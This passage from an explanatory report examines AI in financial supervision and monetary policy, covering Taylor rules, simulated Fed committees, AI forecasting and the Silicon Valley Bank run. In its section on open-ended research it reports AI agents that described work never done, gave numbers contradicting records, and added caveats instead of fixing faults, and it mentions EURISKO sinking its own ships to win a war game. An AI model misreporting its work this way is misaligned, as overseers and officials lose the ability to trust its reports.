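A system can learn how people react to policy if its data include earlier policy changes and what followed them. Danielsson and Uthemann take this point from the econometrician Christopher Sims. They expect AI to do significantly better than the old statistical models that Lucas criticized, because governments have tried many policies. That is encouraging for routine decisions such as small changes in interest rates. Past data help much less in a global crisis, when the authorities may use a measure for the first time.

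### Trust earned on easy tasks

In finance, wrong-way risk means that exposure to a danger grows as the danger grows. A lender takes this risk when it accepts a company's own shares as security for a loan to that company, since the shares lose their value just when the company can't repay. Danielsson and Uthemann see a version of this risk in the way AI gains trust.

Imagine that the system at Northmoor's supervisor checks 20,000 quarterly reports and makes 20 mistakes. The authority then lets it flag weak banks, which it also does well, and two years later asks it how to stop a run on several banks at once. By then its record looks excellent, but almost all of it comes from checking reports. Daníelsson and Uthemann compare this to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. In slides from December 2025, Daníelsson writes that AI knows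 the least when it is needed the most.

The shortage of comparable cases is a fairly direct reason to expect AI to become less reliable as decisions become more important. There is less evidence for the prediction that organisations will trust AI with those decisions anyway. Danielsson and Uthemann don't believe financial firms' promises to keep people in the loop, because those that remove people gain a competitive advantage. Central banks don't compete for customers, but they do have budgets, and the FCA's flat staff numbers suggest that public authorities face a similar pressure.

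One safeguard would be to test a system on the task it is about to be given, regardless of how it has performed on others. Danielsson and Uthemann propose benchmark tasks and tabletop exercises in which AI responds to hypothetical crises. This would catch some bad advice, but experts would have to use their judgement to grade the answers, since nobody knows for certain how a hypothetical crisis would have ended.

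### Do officials know any better?

Officials are short of crisis data too, since a typical central banker may face one financial crisis or surge of inflation in a career. Danielsson and Uthemann call crisis resolution as difficult for AI as for human regulators, "if not more so", and their 2025 paper says only that AI will have no intrinsic advantage over human macroprudential supervisors. Taken literally, the 2025 claim puts AI and humans on the same level, so scarce data alone does not justify leaving decisions to people.

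In *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, Danielsson concedes that human decision-makers "mess up more often than AI", but gives several reasons for keeping them. One is that officials know some history, politics and ethics, so they don't need every limit spelled out. In the 1980s, a program called EURISKO won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships. Human admirals don't need a rule against that. This reason is now weaker, because by 2024 Danielsson and Uthemann had asked ChatGPT whether admirals may sink their own ships and received a sensible, nuanced answer, although they suspect that its training data included the EURISKO case.

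He also argues that committee members bring different views of the world, whereas an AI system relies on only one. An authority could consult several models, as Danielsson and Uthemann recommend. But a few companies supply the leading models and train them on similar data, so five models may give fewer than five independent assessments. Committee members who all attended the same few universities may also think alike, but they can still disagree for reasons that no shared supplier controls.

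The argument from scarce data also applies best to older AI that only finds patterns in figures. Language models in 2026 can draw on histories of past crises and on economic theory to reason about a case that has no close precedent. Daníelsson gives an example. In January 2025 the Bank of Canada estimated that a 25% US tariff would reduce GDP by 6%. The Chinese model DeepSeek built its own economic model in 12 seconds and estimated 4%, with a range of 1% to 8%. The speed is impressive and the estimate isn't absurd, but the range is too wide to settle most of what a finance minister would have to decide.

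An AI system can't learn from text how policymakers will react to the next crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann observe that policymakers keep their intentions vague, rotate out of office and don't know how they would react until they see the circumstances. Human advisers don't know in advance either, but they can sit in the meeting where policymakers work out their response.

### Which criteria do better models relax?

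In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a verifiable result and on open-ended ones. Fraud screening is mostly verifiable, since a payment eventually turns out to be fraudulent or not. Crisis response is open-ended because the people involved have to decide what success means and may have to abandon a plan within a day.

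Part of their evidence comes from a test in which agents took on the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, whose original authors then graded the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. According to a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents had six days but gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats and carried on. These habits would be harmful in a team handling a crisis. The sample is only two papers, though, and the graders knew that AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach.

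Larger tests give similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, October 2026) reports on nine agents that each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions that the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that was never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. An official who receives a forty-page crisis plan at midnight is unlikely to find such errors.

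AI can also fail at tasks whose results are easy to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published. Progress was easy to measure, but the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gains. The agents seem to have lacked a new idea, which a crisis unlike the last one may also require. None of these experiments concerned economic policy. Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so the results may soon be out of date.

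Better models already relax the data criterion somewhat, because theory and text can substitute for some of the missing cases. They relax the mutability criterion more, because a classifier trained under last year's rules needs new examples, while a language model can apply an amended rulebook the same day. But the rulebook doesn't show how banks will behave under the new rules, so Goodhart's and Lucas's points still apply.

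The gain is smaller with objectives. A good model needs less explicit instruction than EURISKO did, but even this isn't assured. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, though this is one reviewer's impression of one model. In a global crisis, the people in charge often want incompatible things, so even a model that understood its instructions perfectly would need somebody to choose between taxpayers and depositors.

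Better models make mistakes less often, but they don't reduce the harm a given mistake does, and they may spread it to more banks. If one of forty supervisors has a wrong idea about mortgage lenders, the error is limited to the ten banks she oversees. If the authority uses a single model for all 400 banks, the same error affects every mortgage lender in the country.

The criteria of authority and responsibility depend on law and politics, so they change through legislation rather than through better software. If a parliament gave one agency the power to resolve any bank on its own, "who decides" in the row for large bank failures would change from "several" to "one body", even if the model stayed the same. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society, and they want serious reform of institutions.

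## Could an algorithm set interest rates?

Interest-rate decisions don't fit neatly into any of Danielsson and Uthemann's seven groups of tasks. A single committee makes them on a published timetable and under a legal mandate, all of which favours automation. But there are only about eight decisions a year to learn from, the goals of stable prices and high employment can conflict, and a serious mistake can cause many people to lose their jobs or savings.

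The most modest proposal for giving software a larger role is that AI should supply forecasts to a human committee. Another is that the central bank should publish a formula for the rate and explain every departure from it, which requires no AI. The most radical would give an AI system the power to set the rate. People often support one of these proposals with arguments for another. The case for a formula is decades older than useful AI forecasts, and it concerns policymakers' temptations as much as their errors.

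### Why tie a central bank's hands?

In 1960 the American economist Milton Friedman proposed that the Federal Reserve stop trying to steer the economy and let the quantity of money grow at a fixed rate, between 3% and 5% a year. He thought officials knew too little to do better. A change in policy takes many months to affect spending, and the delay varies, so a central bank that tightens in a boom may deepen the next slump. But a fixed growth rate works only if a given amount of money supports a predictable amount of spending. In the 1980s that relationship became unreliable, and central banks largely abandoned money targets.

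Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a different argument in 1977, which applies even to fully competent officials. Suppose a central bank promises 2% inflation, and workers and firms believe it and agree on wages for the coming year. The bank can then let inflation rise to 4%, and firms will hire more people for a while, as in the Phillips curve example. A bank that cares about jobs therefore has a reason to break its promise.

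As an invented example, suppose inflation exceeds the 2% target by x percentage points, when people expected it to exceed the target by e. The bank counts x² points of harm from inflation and a gain of 4 points for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds expectations, so the net harm is x² − 4(x − e).

| People expect | The bank delivers | Harm from inflation | Gain from extra jobs | Total harm |
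|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 4% | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 4% | 4% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4% | 2% | 0 | −8 | 8 |

If people expect 2% inflation, the bank does best by delivering 4%. But people can work this out, so they expect 4% and negotiate higher wages. If the bank then kept inflation at 2%, firms would face wages they couldn't afford and would lay people off. So it delivers 4%, nobody gains a job, and the country is worse off than if the bank had been unable to break its promise of 2%. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan beforehand is no longer the best choice once people have acted on it.

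A more intelligent decision-maker would have the same problem. The total harm is smallest at x = 2 whatever people expect, so an AI system that minimised it afresh at every meeting would also deliver 4%. A commitment that nobody can easily undo would help, and a simple rule written into law may provide that better than a neural network.

Some central bankers doubt that the temptation is real. Alan Blinder, vice chair of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, wrote that he never felt it there. Many governments have also chosen a looser remedy than a formula, giving the central bank independence and a public inflation target but letting its officials choose the rate.

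### One formula, several answers

The best-known formula comes from the Stanford economist John Taylor, who showed in 1993 that it closely tracked the Federal Reserve's recent decisions:

interest rate = inflation + neutral real rate + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. The neutral real rate is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. With inflation at 3%, an output gap of 1% and a neutral rate of 2%, the formula gives 3 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6%. Each extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the interest rate, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after accounting for inflation.

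Nobody can observe the neutral rate, although statisticians can measure inflation reasonably well. Taylor assumed it was 2%, but by 2019 the long-run projections of Federal Reserve officials implied about 0.5%. With that figure, his formula gives an interest rate of 4.5% instead of 6%. If lenders passed the difference on in full, a household with a $300,000 variable-rate mortgage would pay $4,500 a year more in interest under Taylor's assumption than under the later estimate.

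The output gap causes a similar problem, because economists estimate it from figures that statisticians later revise. In 2001 Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, recalculated Taylor's rule using the data officials had at each date, and the results differed considerably from those based on revised data. Suppose inflation is 3%, the neutral rate is 2% and the first estimate of the gap is −3%. The formula gives an interest rate of 4%. If economists later revise the gap to +1%, the formula gives 6%. Orphanides argued that errors of this kind help explain the high inflation of the 1970s, when officials thought the economy had far more spare capacity than it did. A central bank that followed Taylor's formula would have made much the same mistake.

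AI models don't agree on these inputs either. In Platformonomics' *Federal Reserve Issues Federal Agentic Market Committee Statement (October 2026)* (2026), the blogger Charles Fitzgerald gave three models the same instructions, with Taylor's rule as the default, and asked them to set the US rate, then 3.75–4%. Putting their inputs into Taylor's original formula gives these rates:

| Model | Neutral real rate | Inflation | Output gap | Taylor's formula gives | Model's recommendation |
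|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1% | About 3% | About 0% | 4.5% | Hold |
| ChatGPT | 0.75% | 3.4% | 0% | 4.85% | Hold |
| Gemini | 1–1.25% | 3.4% | −0.2% to 0% | 5–5.35% | Raise by 0.25 points |

All three models recommended a rate well below the formula's. The prompt allowed this, since it limited the size of changes and called for caution when data were missing or in conflict. The mock committee therefore exercised discretion, much as real committees do, and split two to one. This was a blogger's experiment and provides little evidence of how often these models would disagree, but it shows that an instruction to follow Taylor's rule leaves a lot undecided.

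### Learning a rule in a model economy

Perhaps software can find a better formula. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, used a program that tries actions, receives a score after each one and gradually shifts to those that score well. The program needs a simulated economy to train on, so they built one from quarterly US data for 1987 to 2007. One equation calculates the output gap and another calculates inflation, each from recent values of the output gap, inflation and the interest rate. They built one version with linear equations and another with small neural networks, which fit the data 35% better.

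Each simulated quarter, the program receives inflation and the output gap, sets an interest rate, and loses points if the economy misses its targets. Hinterlang and Tänzer then replayed the historical period using the rules the program had learned, all of which performed better than both the usual formulas and the Federal Reserve's actual rates. In the economy simulated with a neural network, linear rules reduced the penalty for missed targets by over 35%, and nonlinear rules by over 43%.

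These gains depend on the assumption that people would have behaved the same way under a different rule, which Lucas warned against. Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge this, so they also tested the learned linear rules in 11 other models of the US economy that allow for changing expectations. These rules generally kept the economy steadier than the common formulas there too, but the test left out the nonlinear rules, which had shown the largest gains. The original data also stop just before the 2008 financial crisis.

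A learned rule is still a rule because, after training, it gives the same rate for the same inputs. A central bank could therefore publish it and commit to it, though the public would find a neural network much harder to follow than Taylor's one-line formula. The learned rule also needs the output gap as an input, so Orphanides's problem remains. Someone also has to decide how many points the program loses for inflation and for lost output.

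### Simulated Federal Reserve committees

Another approach is to have language models imitate the people who set the rate. In the United States, these are the twelve voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC): seven governors in Washington and five presidents of regional Reserve Banks. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulated each member using OpenAI's GPT-4o and a profile drawn from the member's biography, speeches and past leanings.

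Before each meeting, the simulated members receive the economic figures available at the time, along with the previous rate and policy statement. Each recommends a rate. They discuss first the economy and then the rate, and the simulated chair makes a proposal. If a majority votes against it, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates instead. Kazinnik and Sinclair ran 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026 and measured the errors in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

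| Method | Average error, all meetings | Correct direction, all meetings | Average error, 74 meetings with a change | Correct direction, 74 meetings with a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Same opinions, combined by a voting formula | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| Always predict no change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

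The simulation's error of 8.3 basis points is small partly because each forecast starts from the actual previous rate, and the Fed usually leaves its rate alone. Always predicting no change would have given an error of only 12.6 basis points. The results for the 74 meetings with a change are more impressive. Discussion didn't improve the forecasts, since a fixed voting formula did about as well with the members' initial opinions. But discussion did help the simulated members agree. Dissent rose by about 40% when Kazinnik and Sinclair removed parts of it.

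The score measures agreement with the Fed, whether or not the Fed was right. In January 2022 the simulated committee chose 0.42%, in effect a first increase, while the real one stayed at 0.125%. Inflation was already high, and later that year the Fed raised its rate by 0.75 points four times in a row. Starting earlier might well have been better policy, but the January result counts as one of the simulation's twelve largest errors. Similarly, the big gap between the simulation and the Taylor rule shows that the Fed didn't follow the rule, not that the rule would have done worse.

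A second simulated committee predicts the Fed well. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75% accuracy for the meetings of 2023 and 2024. There were 16 scheduled meetings in those years, so this presumably means 15 correct predictions, and one more miss would have lowered the figure to 87.5%.

### Has the model already read the answer?

GPT-4o's training data cover the period of most of these meetings. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked the model for the rate changes without giving it any economic data, its answers were correct for 97.2% of the meetings. They still doubt that memory explains their results. The average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings in the training period and 9.1 for the 22 after it. Nine of the ten largest errors also came at meetings for which the model could give the correct rate change without data, such as the emergency cut of March 2020.

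This is fairly good evidence that the simulation doesn't simply look up the answer. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because 22 meetings is a small sample and the profiles of past members may contain some hindsight. Forecasts recorded in advance are a cleaner test. In April 2026 an early version of the simulation predicted a cut at that month's meeting and an increase in June, but the Fed made no change at either. Kazinnik and Sinclair then corrected the software, and the new version gets both meetings right, but only in retrospect. In July they began recording each forecast publicly in the week before the decision.

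With inflation forecasts, memory has clearly made language models look better than they were. Faria e Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, found that a Google model beat a leading survey of professional forecasters in most years from 2019 to 2023, but the test asked about a past that the model might have known. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, compared forecasts of the past with forecasts of the future. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025 they asked GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation in the current month and the next twelve. They also asked it to forecast from earlier dates, back to January 2019, and to ignore anything that happened afterwards. For the current month, they compared its answers with the model-based estimates of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland:

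| Months to estimate | Typical error, GPT-4 Turbo (percentage points) | Typical error, Cleveland Fed (percentage points) | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past months, up to the model's likely knowledge cutoff in April 2023 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% | 18% |
| Past months after the cutoff | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% | 8% |
| Months still in progress when asked | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% | 15% |

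The errors here are square roots of the average squared errors that Alam and colleagues report. GPT-4 Turbo's average squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's for months that its training data could have covered, and 7.3 times the Cleveland Fed's when it estimated inflation figures that were not yet published.

Instructing the model to ignore later events evidently doesn't keep them from influencing its forecasts. When prompted to imagine that it was May 2021 and forecast inflation a year ahead, the model gave 8.6% in 17.5% of cases. The actual figure was 8.53%. Inflation hadn't exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and few people in May 2021 would have guessed such a high number.

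GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and it had no internet access in the main test, so it had to estimate inflation without recent data. The simulated Fed committee receives current figures and the previous rate before every meeting, which probably explains much of the difference in how well the two performed after their training data ended. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten web search results, the forecasts varied more but didn't necessarily become more accurate.

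### AI against professional forecasters

Tests on events that haven't happened yet avoid the problem, and newer systems do much better on them. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question in the latest round, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 1.25 points in the spring and 20 points a year earlier. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in a seasonal contest open to both people and machines (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

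To use such systems, a central bank would have to know which ones to consult. A team of all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals each beat every AI system.

Some of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that includes questions generated from economic and financial time series. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on the benchmark's data questions in May 2026. By July, some entries ranked above them in preliminary results. But the institute last asked the superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated their performance since then.

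Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding. Its *Not So Fast* cites a question about the Fed on which the firm's forecasters barely reacted to prominent news and turned out to be right, and argues that an AI system anchored to market prices would have moved with the market. The firm has an obvious interest in defending human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) was written by someone with the opposite interest, since he works with an AI forecasting company. It still compares tournament wins to exhibition results and doesn't accept them as proof that AI forecasters equal human ones, though it considers them close now.

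A central bank that ignored AI forecasts in late 2026 would be ignoring useful information. But setting interest rates is somewhat harder than answering questions in a forecasting tournament. The bank needs to know what inflation would be in two years if it set the rate at 4% and what it would be at 4.5%, and it only learns the outcome for the rate it chose. Tournament questions mostly resolve within months, and the forecasts rarely affect the events.

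### AI forecasts for a human committee

A June 2026 essay in The Wall Street Journal argues that AI will make monetary policy more accurate because central banks work with late and incomplete data. Faster estimates would reduce the errors that Orphanides described, much as the interview tool did for wage growth in Australia. They would help less with the neutral rate, because its exact value is never known.

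Edward Robinson, chief economist of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, said in a speech covered by Finextra that AI models were "not yet capable of providing credible explanations for their own predictions". Central banks rely on structural models, whose equations describe how households, firms and the central bank affect one another. If such a model predicts lower inflation, economists can trace the prediction to, say, weaker consumer spending, and argue about whether that link is plausible. Robinson would use AI in smaller models alongside the structural ones.

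His objection needs some updating, because current AI forecasters write out their reasoning, which the Hindustan Times considers a strength for persuading decision-makers. But a plausible explanation needn't be the real basis for a forecast. Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to name its sources with every answer and found no significant correlation between the sources it cited and the inflation rates it predicted. A committee can still use such a forecast, as it might use one from a good forecaster who doesn't remember how she reached it, but it can't safely infer from the explanation what would change the forecast.

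### A published rule with explained departures

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, would prefer the Fed to forecast less and set interest rates by a rule tied to observed conditions such as inflation and unemployment. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, has set up five task forces to review how it works, including one on AI and productivity. Warsh has argued that AI will make workers so much more productive that the Fed can cut rates. Cato replied in November 2026 that credible estimates of this effect differ by a factor of about ten, and that the Fed couldn't predict its own decisions. Earlier in the year it had seen no chance of a rate increase, and by November it was heading for its second. Cato argues that if AI does raise productivity, the gains will eventually appear in the data and the rule will adjust the rate.

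This would work for the inflation term in Taylor's formula, but less well for the neutral rate, which productivity may affect. *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy*, from SEACEN, which trains staff for Asian central banks, explains that an AI boom could raise the neutral rate by creating new things to invest in, or lower it if the gains go mainly to people who save them. So a central bank with a strict formula would still need a view on AI, at least whenever it updated its estimate of the neutral rate. If it kept Taylor's estimate of 2% when the true figure had fallen to 0.5%, the formula would set interest rates 1.5 points too high.

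One way to handle this is to let the committee depart from the formula if it explains why. Suppose the formula gives 6% and the committee sets 5%. It would have to justify the gap, for instance by stating that it estimates the neutral rate at 1%, and outsiders could check in later years whether it always found reasons to go lower. This weakens the temptation Kydland and Prescott described without forcing officials to follow a bad number. The Fed already publishes what several rules would prescribe. In 2015 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the Fed to adopt its own rule and explain departures from it, but it never became law.

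Neither Cato's argument nor that bill involves giving the decision to AI. A pocket calculator can compute a published formula, and people can still override the result.

### An AI with the power to set the rate

The Blockworks financial newsletter *SimFOMC* argues for an all-AI committee. It reasons that a language model that can reliably predict what people will do at work can also do their work, and that Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation meets this standard. One difficulty is that the simulation depends on the people it would replace. Its profiles draw on the members' recent speeches, and it starts each meeting from the rate and statement that the real committee last agreed on. If the real committee disbanded, the simulation would get no new speeches, rates or statements to work from, and small errors would accumulate from one meeting to the next.

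The composition of the committee also matters a great deal. Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated four meetings in which unemployment rises from 4.3% to 5.4% while inflation stays above 3%, and changed only the members:

| Simulated committee | Interest rate after four meetings |
|---|---|
| Members as of mid-2026 | 2.96% |
| Four members replaced by past officials known for fighting inflation | 4.06% |
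| Four members replaced by past officials known for protecting jobs | 2.38% |

All three committees had the same data, but their rates ended up as much as 1.68 percentage points apart. Whoever writes the profiles for an AI committee would have roughly the power that a president and the Senate now have when they appoint governors.

High unemployment mainly hurts those who lose their jobs, and high inflation hurts people whose wages or savings don't keep up. No forecast can determine how much of one is worth accepting to reduce the other. Many people therefore regard the choice as political and want appointed officials to make it. SEACEN writes that AI can't "navigate the political economy of distributional conflict". That may understate what a current model can do, since it could explain the conflict well, but the stronger objection is that nobody has authorised it to decide which group's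 interests should come first.

Legislators could authorise an algorithm to set interest rates by choosing its weights themselves. With inflation at 3%, a neutral rate of 2% and an output gap of −3%, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of 4%. If parliament doubled the weight on the output gap, the formula would give 2.5%. One advantage is that elected politicians would openly make a choice that committees now make in private. But they would have to choose before knowing whether the next shock would be an oil embargo or a banking crisis, and they might want different weights for each. An appointed committee can respond to each shock as it happens and answer to parliament for the result.

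An AI in charge of the rate might also be less independent than its supporters hope. In another of Kazinnik and Sinclair's experiments, the president demanded a cut of one percentage point. When only the simulated chair was under pressure, the other members voted the proposal down and the rate hardly changed. When all the members learned of a public campaign for the cut, the committee's rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points, although the campaign contained no economic information. A demand for an increase had a similar effect in the other direction. A designer could keep political news out of the system's inputs, but that would also exclude budget announcements, which a rate-setter needs to know about.

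An automated system also raises the question of who may switch it off. If the government can replace the model whenever it dislikes the rate, the public has no more reason to trust a promise of low inflation than it had in Kydland and Prescott's example. If nobody can replace it, a wrong estimate of the neutral rate could keep interest rates too high for years. Parliament could let an independent board override the system and require it to publish its reasons, but then people would again have the final say, much as they would if policymakers published a rule and explained any departures from it.

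Having a committee of people set interest rates also causes very little delay. The committee usually has about six weeks between meetings, which is long enough to question a forecast, ask for another and think the decision over.

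## When is human approval too slow?

A bank run leaves officials far less time than an interest-rate decision. Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment and put most of the money into loans and bonds that they can't sell quickly without a loss. If enough customers withdraw at once, even a sound bank can run out of cash, so each has a reason to withdraw as soon as she expects others to. An official who has to read a file, consult colleagues and get a signature may finish after the money has gone. Even someone who thinks people have better judgement in a crisis might therefore prefer a crude automated response within minutes to a wiser human one the next day.

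### Forty billion dollars in a day

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, put much of the new money into long-term bonds, and had large paper losses when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure.

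On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. On Thursday customers withdrew over $40 billion. By Friday morning the bank had told supervisors that it expected to lose over $100 billion more that day, and California's regulator closed it. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* compares this with two runs from 2008:

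| Bank | Withdrawals | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia, 2008 | About $10 billion | 8 days | $1.25 billion |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | $19 billion | 16 days | $1.2 billion |
| SVB, 9 March 2023 | Over $40 billion | 1 day | Over $40 billion |

In the letter introducing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) suggests that social media, a close network of depositors and instant withdrawals may have fundamentally changed the speed of bank runs. None of this required AI; the depositors were people with phones, and many of them knew the same few investors.

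### Sixteen months of warnings

Supervisors had known about the bank's weaknesses for a long time. They sent it six findings about liquidity in November 2021, sixteen months before the run. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, which broke a regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action. Supervisors instead accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". They noticed problems with interest-rate risk in three annual examinations but issued a formal finding only in November 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers.

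The Federal Reserve had also spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement. The draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank "too deliberative". Supervisors felt pressure to collect more evidence before they acted, and they usually sought agreement between staff in San Francisco and Washington before changing a rating. The bank's good rating from its years as a smaller firm also made a downgrade harder to justify.

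In the bank's last two days, events moved faster than officials could respond, but the Federal Reserve thinks that better access to emergency funding would probably not have saved it. In the sixteen months before that, supervisors had enough time and information to act, but they hesitated. A better model would have added little to what they knew, since a February 2023 briefing to the Federal Reserve's Board had already named the bank as an example of "significant safety and soundness risks". A rule that automatically triggered an order after a failed stress test might have helped a good deal, and it would not have required AI.

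Officials can also move quickly when they have to. By Sunday evening the US authorities had guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, and the Federal Reserve had announced a new lending programme for other banks. That took about two days, while most banks and markets were closed. Officials would have had less time if the run had begun on a Monday morning.

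### When AI decides whether to run

Danielsson and Uthemann think the next crisis could unfold in minutes or hours, because banks will let AI manage their cash. They argue that after a shock, every bank has to choose whether to stay or run. Staying means doing nothing or buying what others sell too cheaply, while running means selling risky assets and pulling money out of other institutions. Staying pays off if the shock fades. If the shock grows into a crisis, the first bank to run gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt.

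Suppose Northmoor Bank can sell its riskier bonds now at a loss of 0.3 billion. If it keeps them, it loses 2 billion if the other banks run and the central bank doesn't lend in time. It loses nothing if the shock fades or the central bank lends in time. Northmoor's AI system estimates a 20% chance that the other banks will run. With no chance of central bank help, the bank would lose 0.4 billion on average by keeping the bonds (20% of 2 billion), so the system should sell. It should keep them only if there is more than a 25% chance that help would come in time, because the average loss is then below 0.3 billion.

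The other banks' systems are running the same calculation, probably on similar data. If Northmoor's system predicts that they are all about to sell, the 20% becomes 100%, and the system should stay only if it estimates the chance of help at more than 85%.

A central bank committee that needs six hours to approve a loan will be in time for a run that takes three days, but not for one that takes an hour. AI systems that account for this delay will sell at once, causing the run that the committee was supposed to stop. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore write that keeping a human in the loop may be not only insufficient but counterproductive. In their formal model, faster AI makes banks run in situations where they would otherwise stay, and a lending facility that the central bank commits to in advance can prevent runs.

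The same mechanism can calm markets. If the systems all stay in the market, they buy what frightened investors sell and the shock disappears. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to smooth out small disturbances and amplify large ones. An authority that watches the small ones might conclude that AI has made the financial system safer.

AI systems have taken part in bank runs in some experiments, though none involved real banks. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) put several language-model agents into simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding campaigns, where each agent's decision affects the others, and found collective fragility in all three. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) used language models to simulate depositors in the bank runs of March 2023. The withdrawal rate was 81.3% for uninsured depositors and 34.5% for insured ones. The panic spread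 to a simulated First Republic, which failed, but hardly affected a well-capitalised regional bank. This pattern is plausible, but the simulation's builders set how strongly distress spreads to safe banks, and the models' training data may have included accounts of the real runs.

Most financial firms haven't yet given AI this much control. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. In a survey ECB president Christine Lagarde cited this year, 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. But Danielsson and Uthemann write that some banks already use AI extensively to manage liquidity,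 the function that matters most in a run. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators have been asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they would shut them down.

### Central bank loans without a signature

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks commit in advance to lending facilities that open automatically when market indicators cross set thresholds. Banks could then borrow cash or securities immediately. Large non-banks, such as investment funds that dominate an important market, might need access too.

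Deposit insurance already works partly this way. A customer who knows she will get her money back has no reason to join a bank run, so the insurer may never have to pay. In Northmoor's case, a credible promise to lend raises the chance of timely help to 100%. Keeping the bonds then costs nothing, whatever the other banks do.

The main safeguards are collateral requirements and haircuts, both set in advance. A haircut is the part of the collateral's value that the central bank won't lend against. With a haircut of 10%, bonds worth 1 billion secure a loan of 900 million. The central bank loses money only if the borrower fails and the bonds have meanwhile fallen by more than 10%.

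SVB would have been a poor candidate for such a loan. It hadn't tested its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022 and didn't have the right collateral arrangements in place. At the end of that year, securities made up 55% of its $212 billion in assets, or about $117 billion. Pledging all of them at book value with a 10% haircut would have raised about $105 billion, but depositors had withdrawn or were about to withdraw over $140 billion. SVB would also have had to pledge its loans to start-ups, and someone would have had to value those overnight. An automatic facility can be fast only if banks lodge their collateral, and the central bank values it, long before a run.

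*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* tests commitments among the participants themselves. The bank can pay agents who promise not to withdraw, it can ask for unpaid promises, or the agents can form their own coalition. SVB's depositors coordinated their exit through a small network, so in principle they could have coordinated to stay. But a depositor may save her company by breaking a promise to stay, so somebody would have to enforce it.

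### Halts, interventions and buffers

Financial authorities already use several triggers, with varying freedom to depart from them:

| Device | What sets it off | What follows | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
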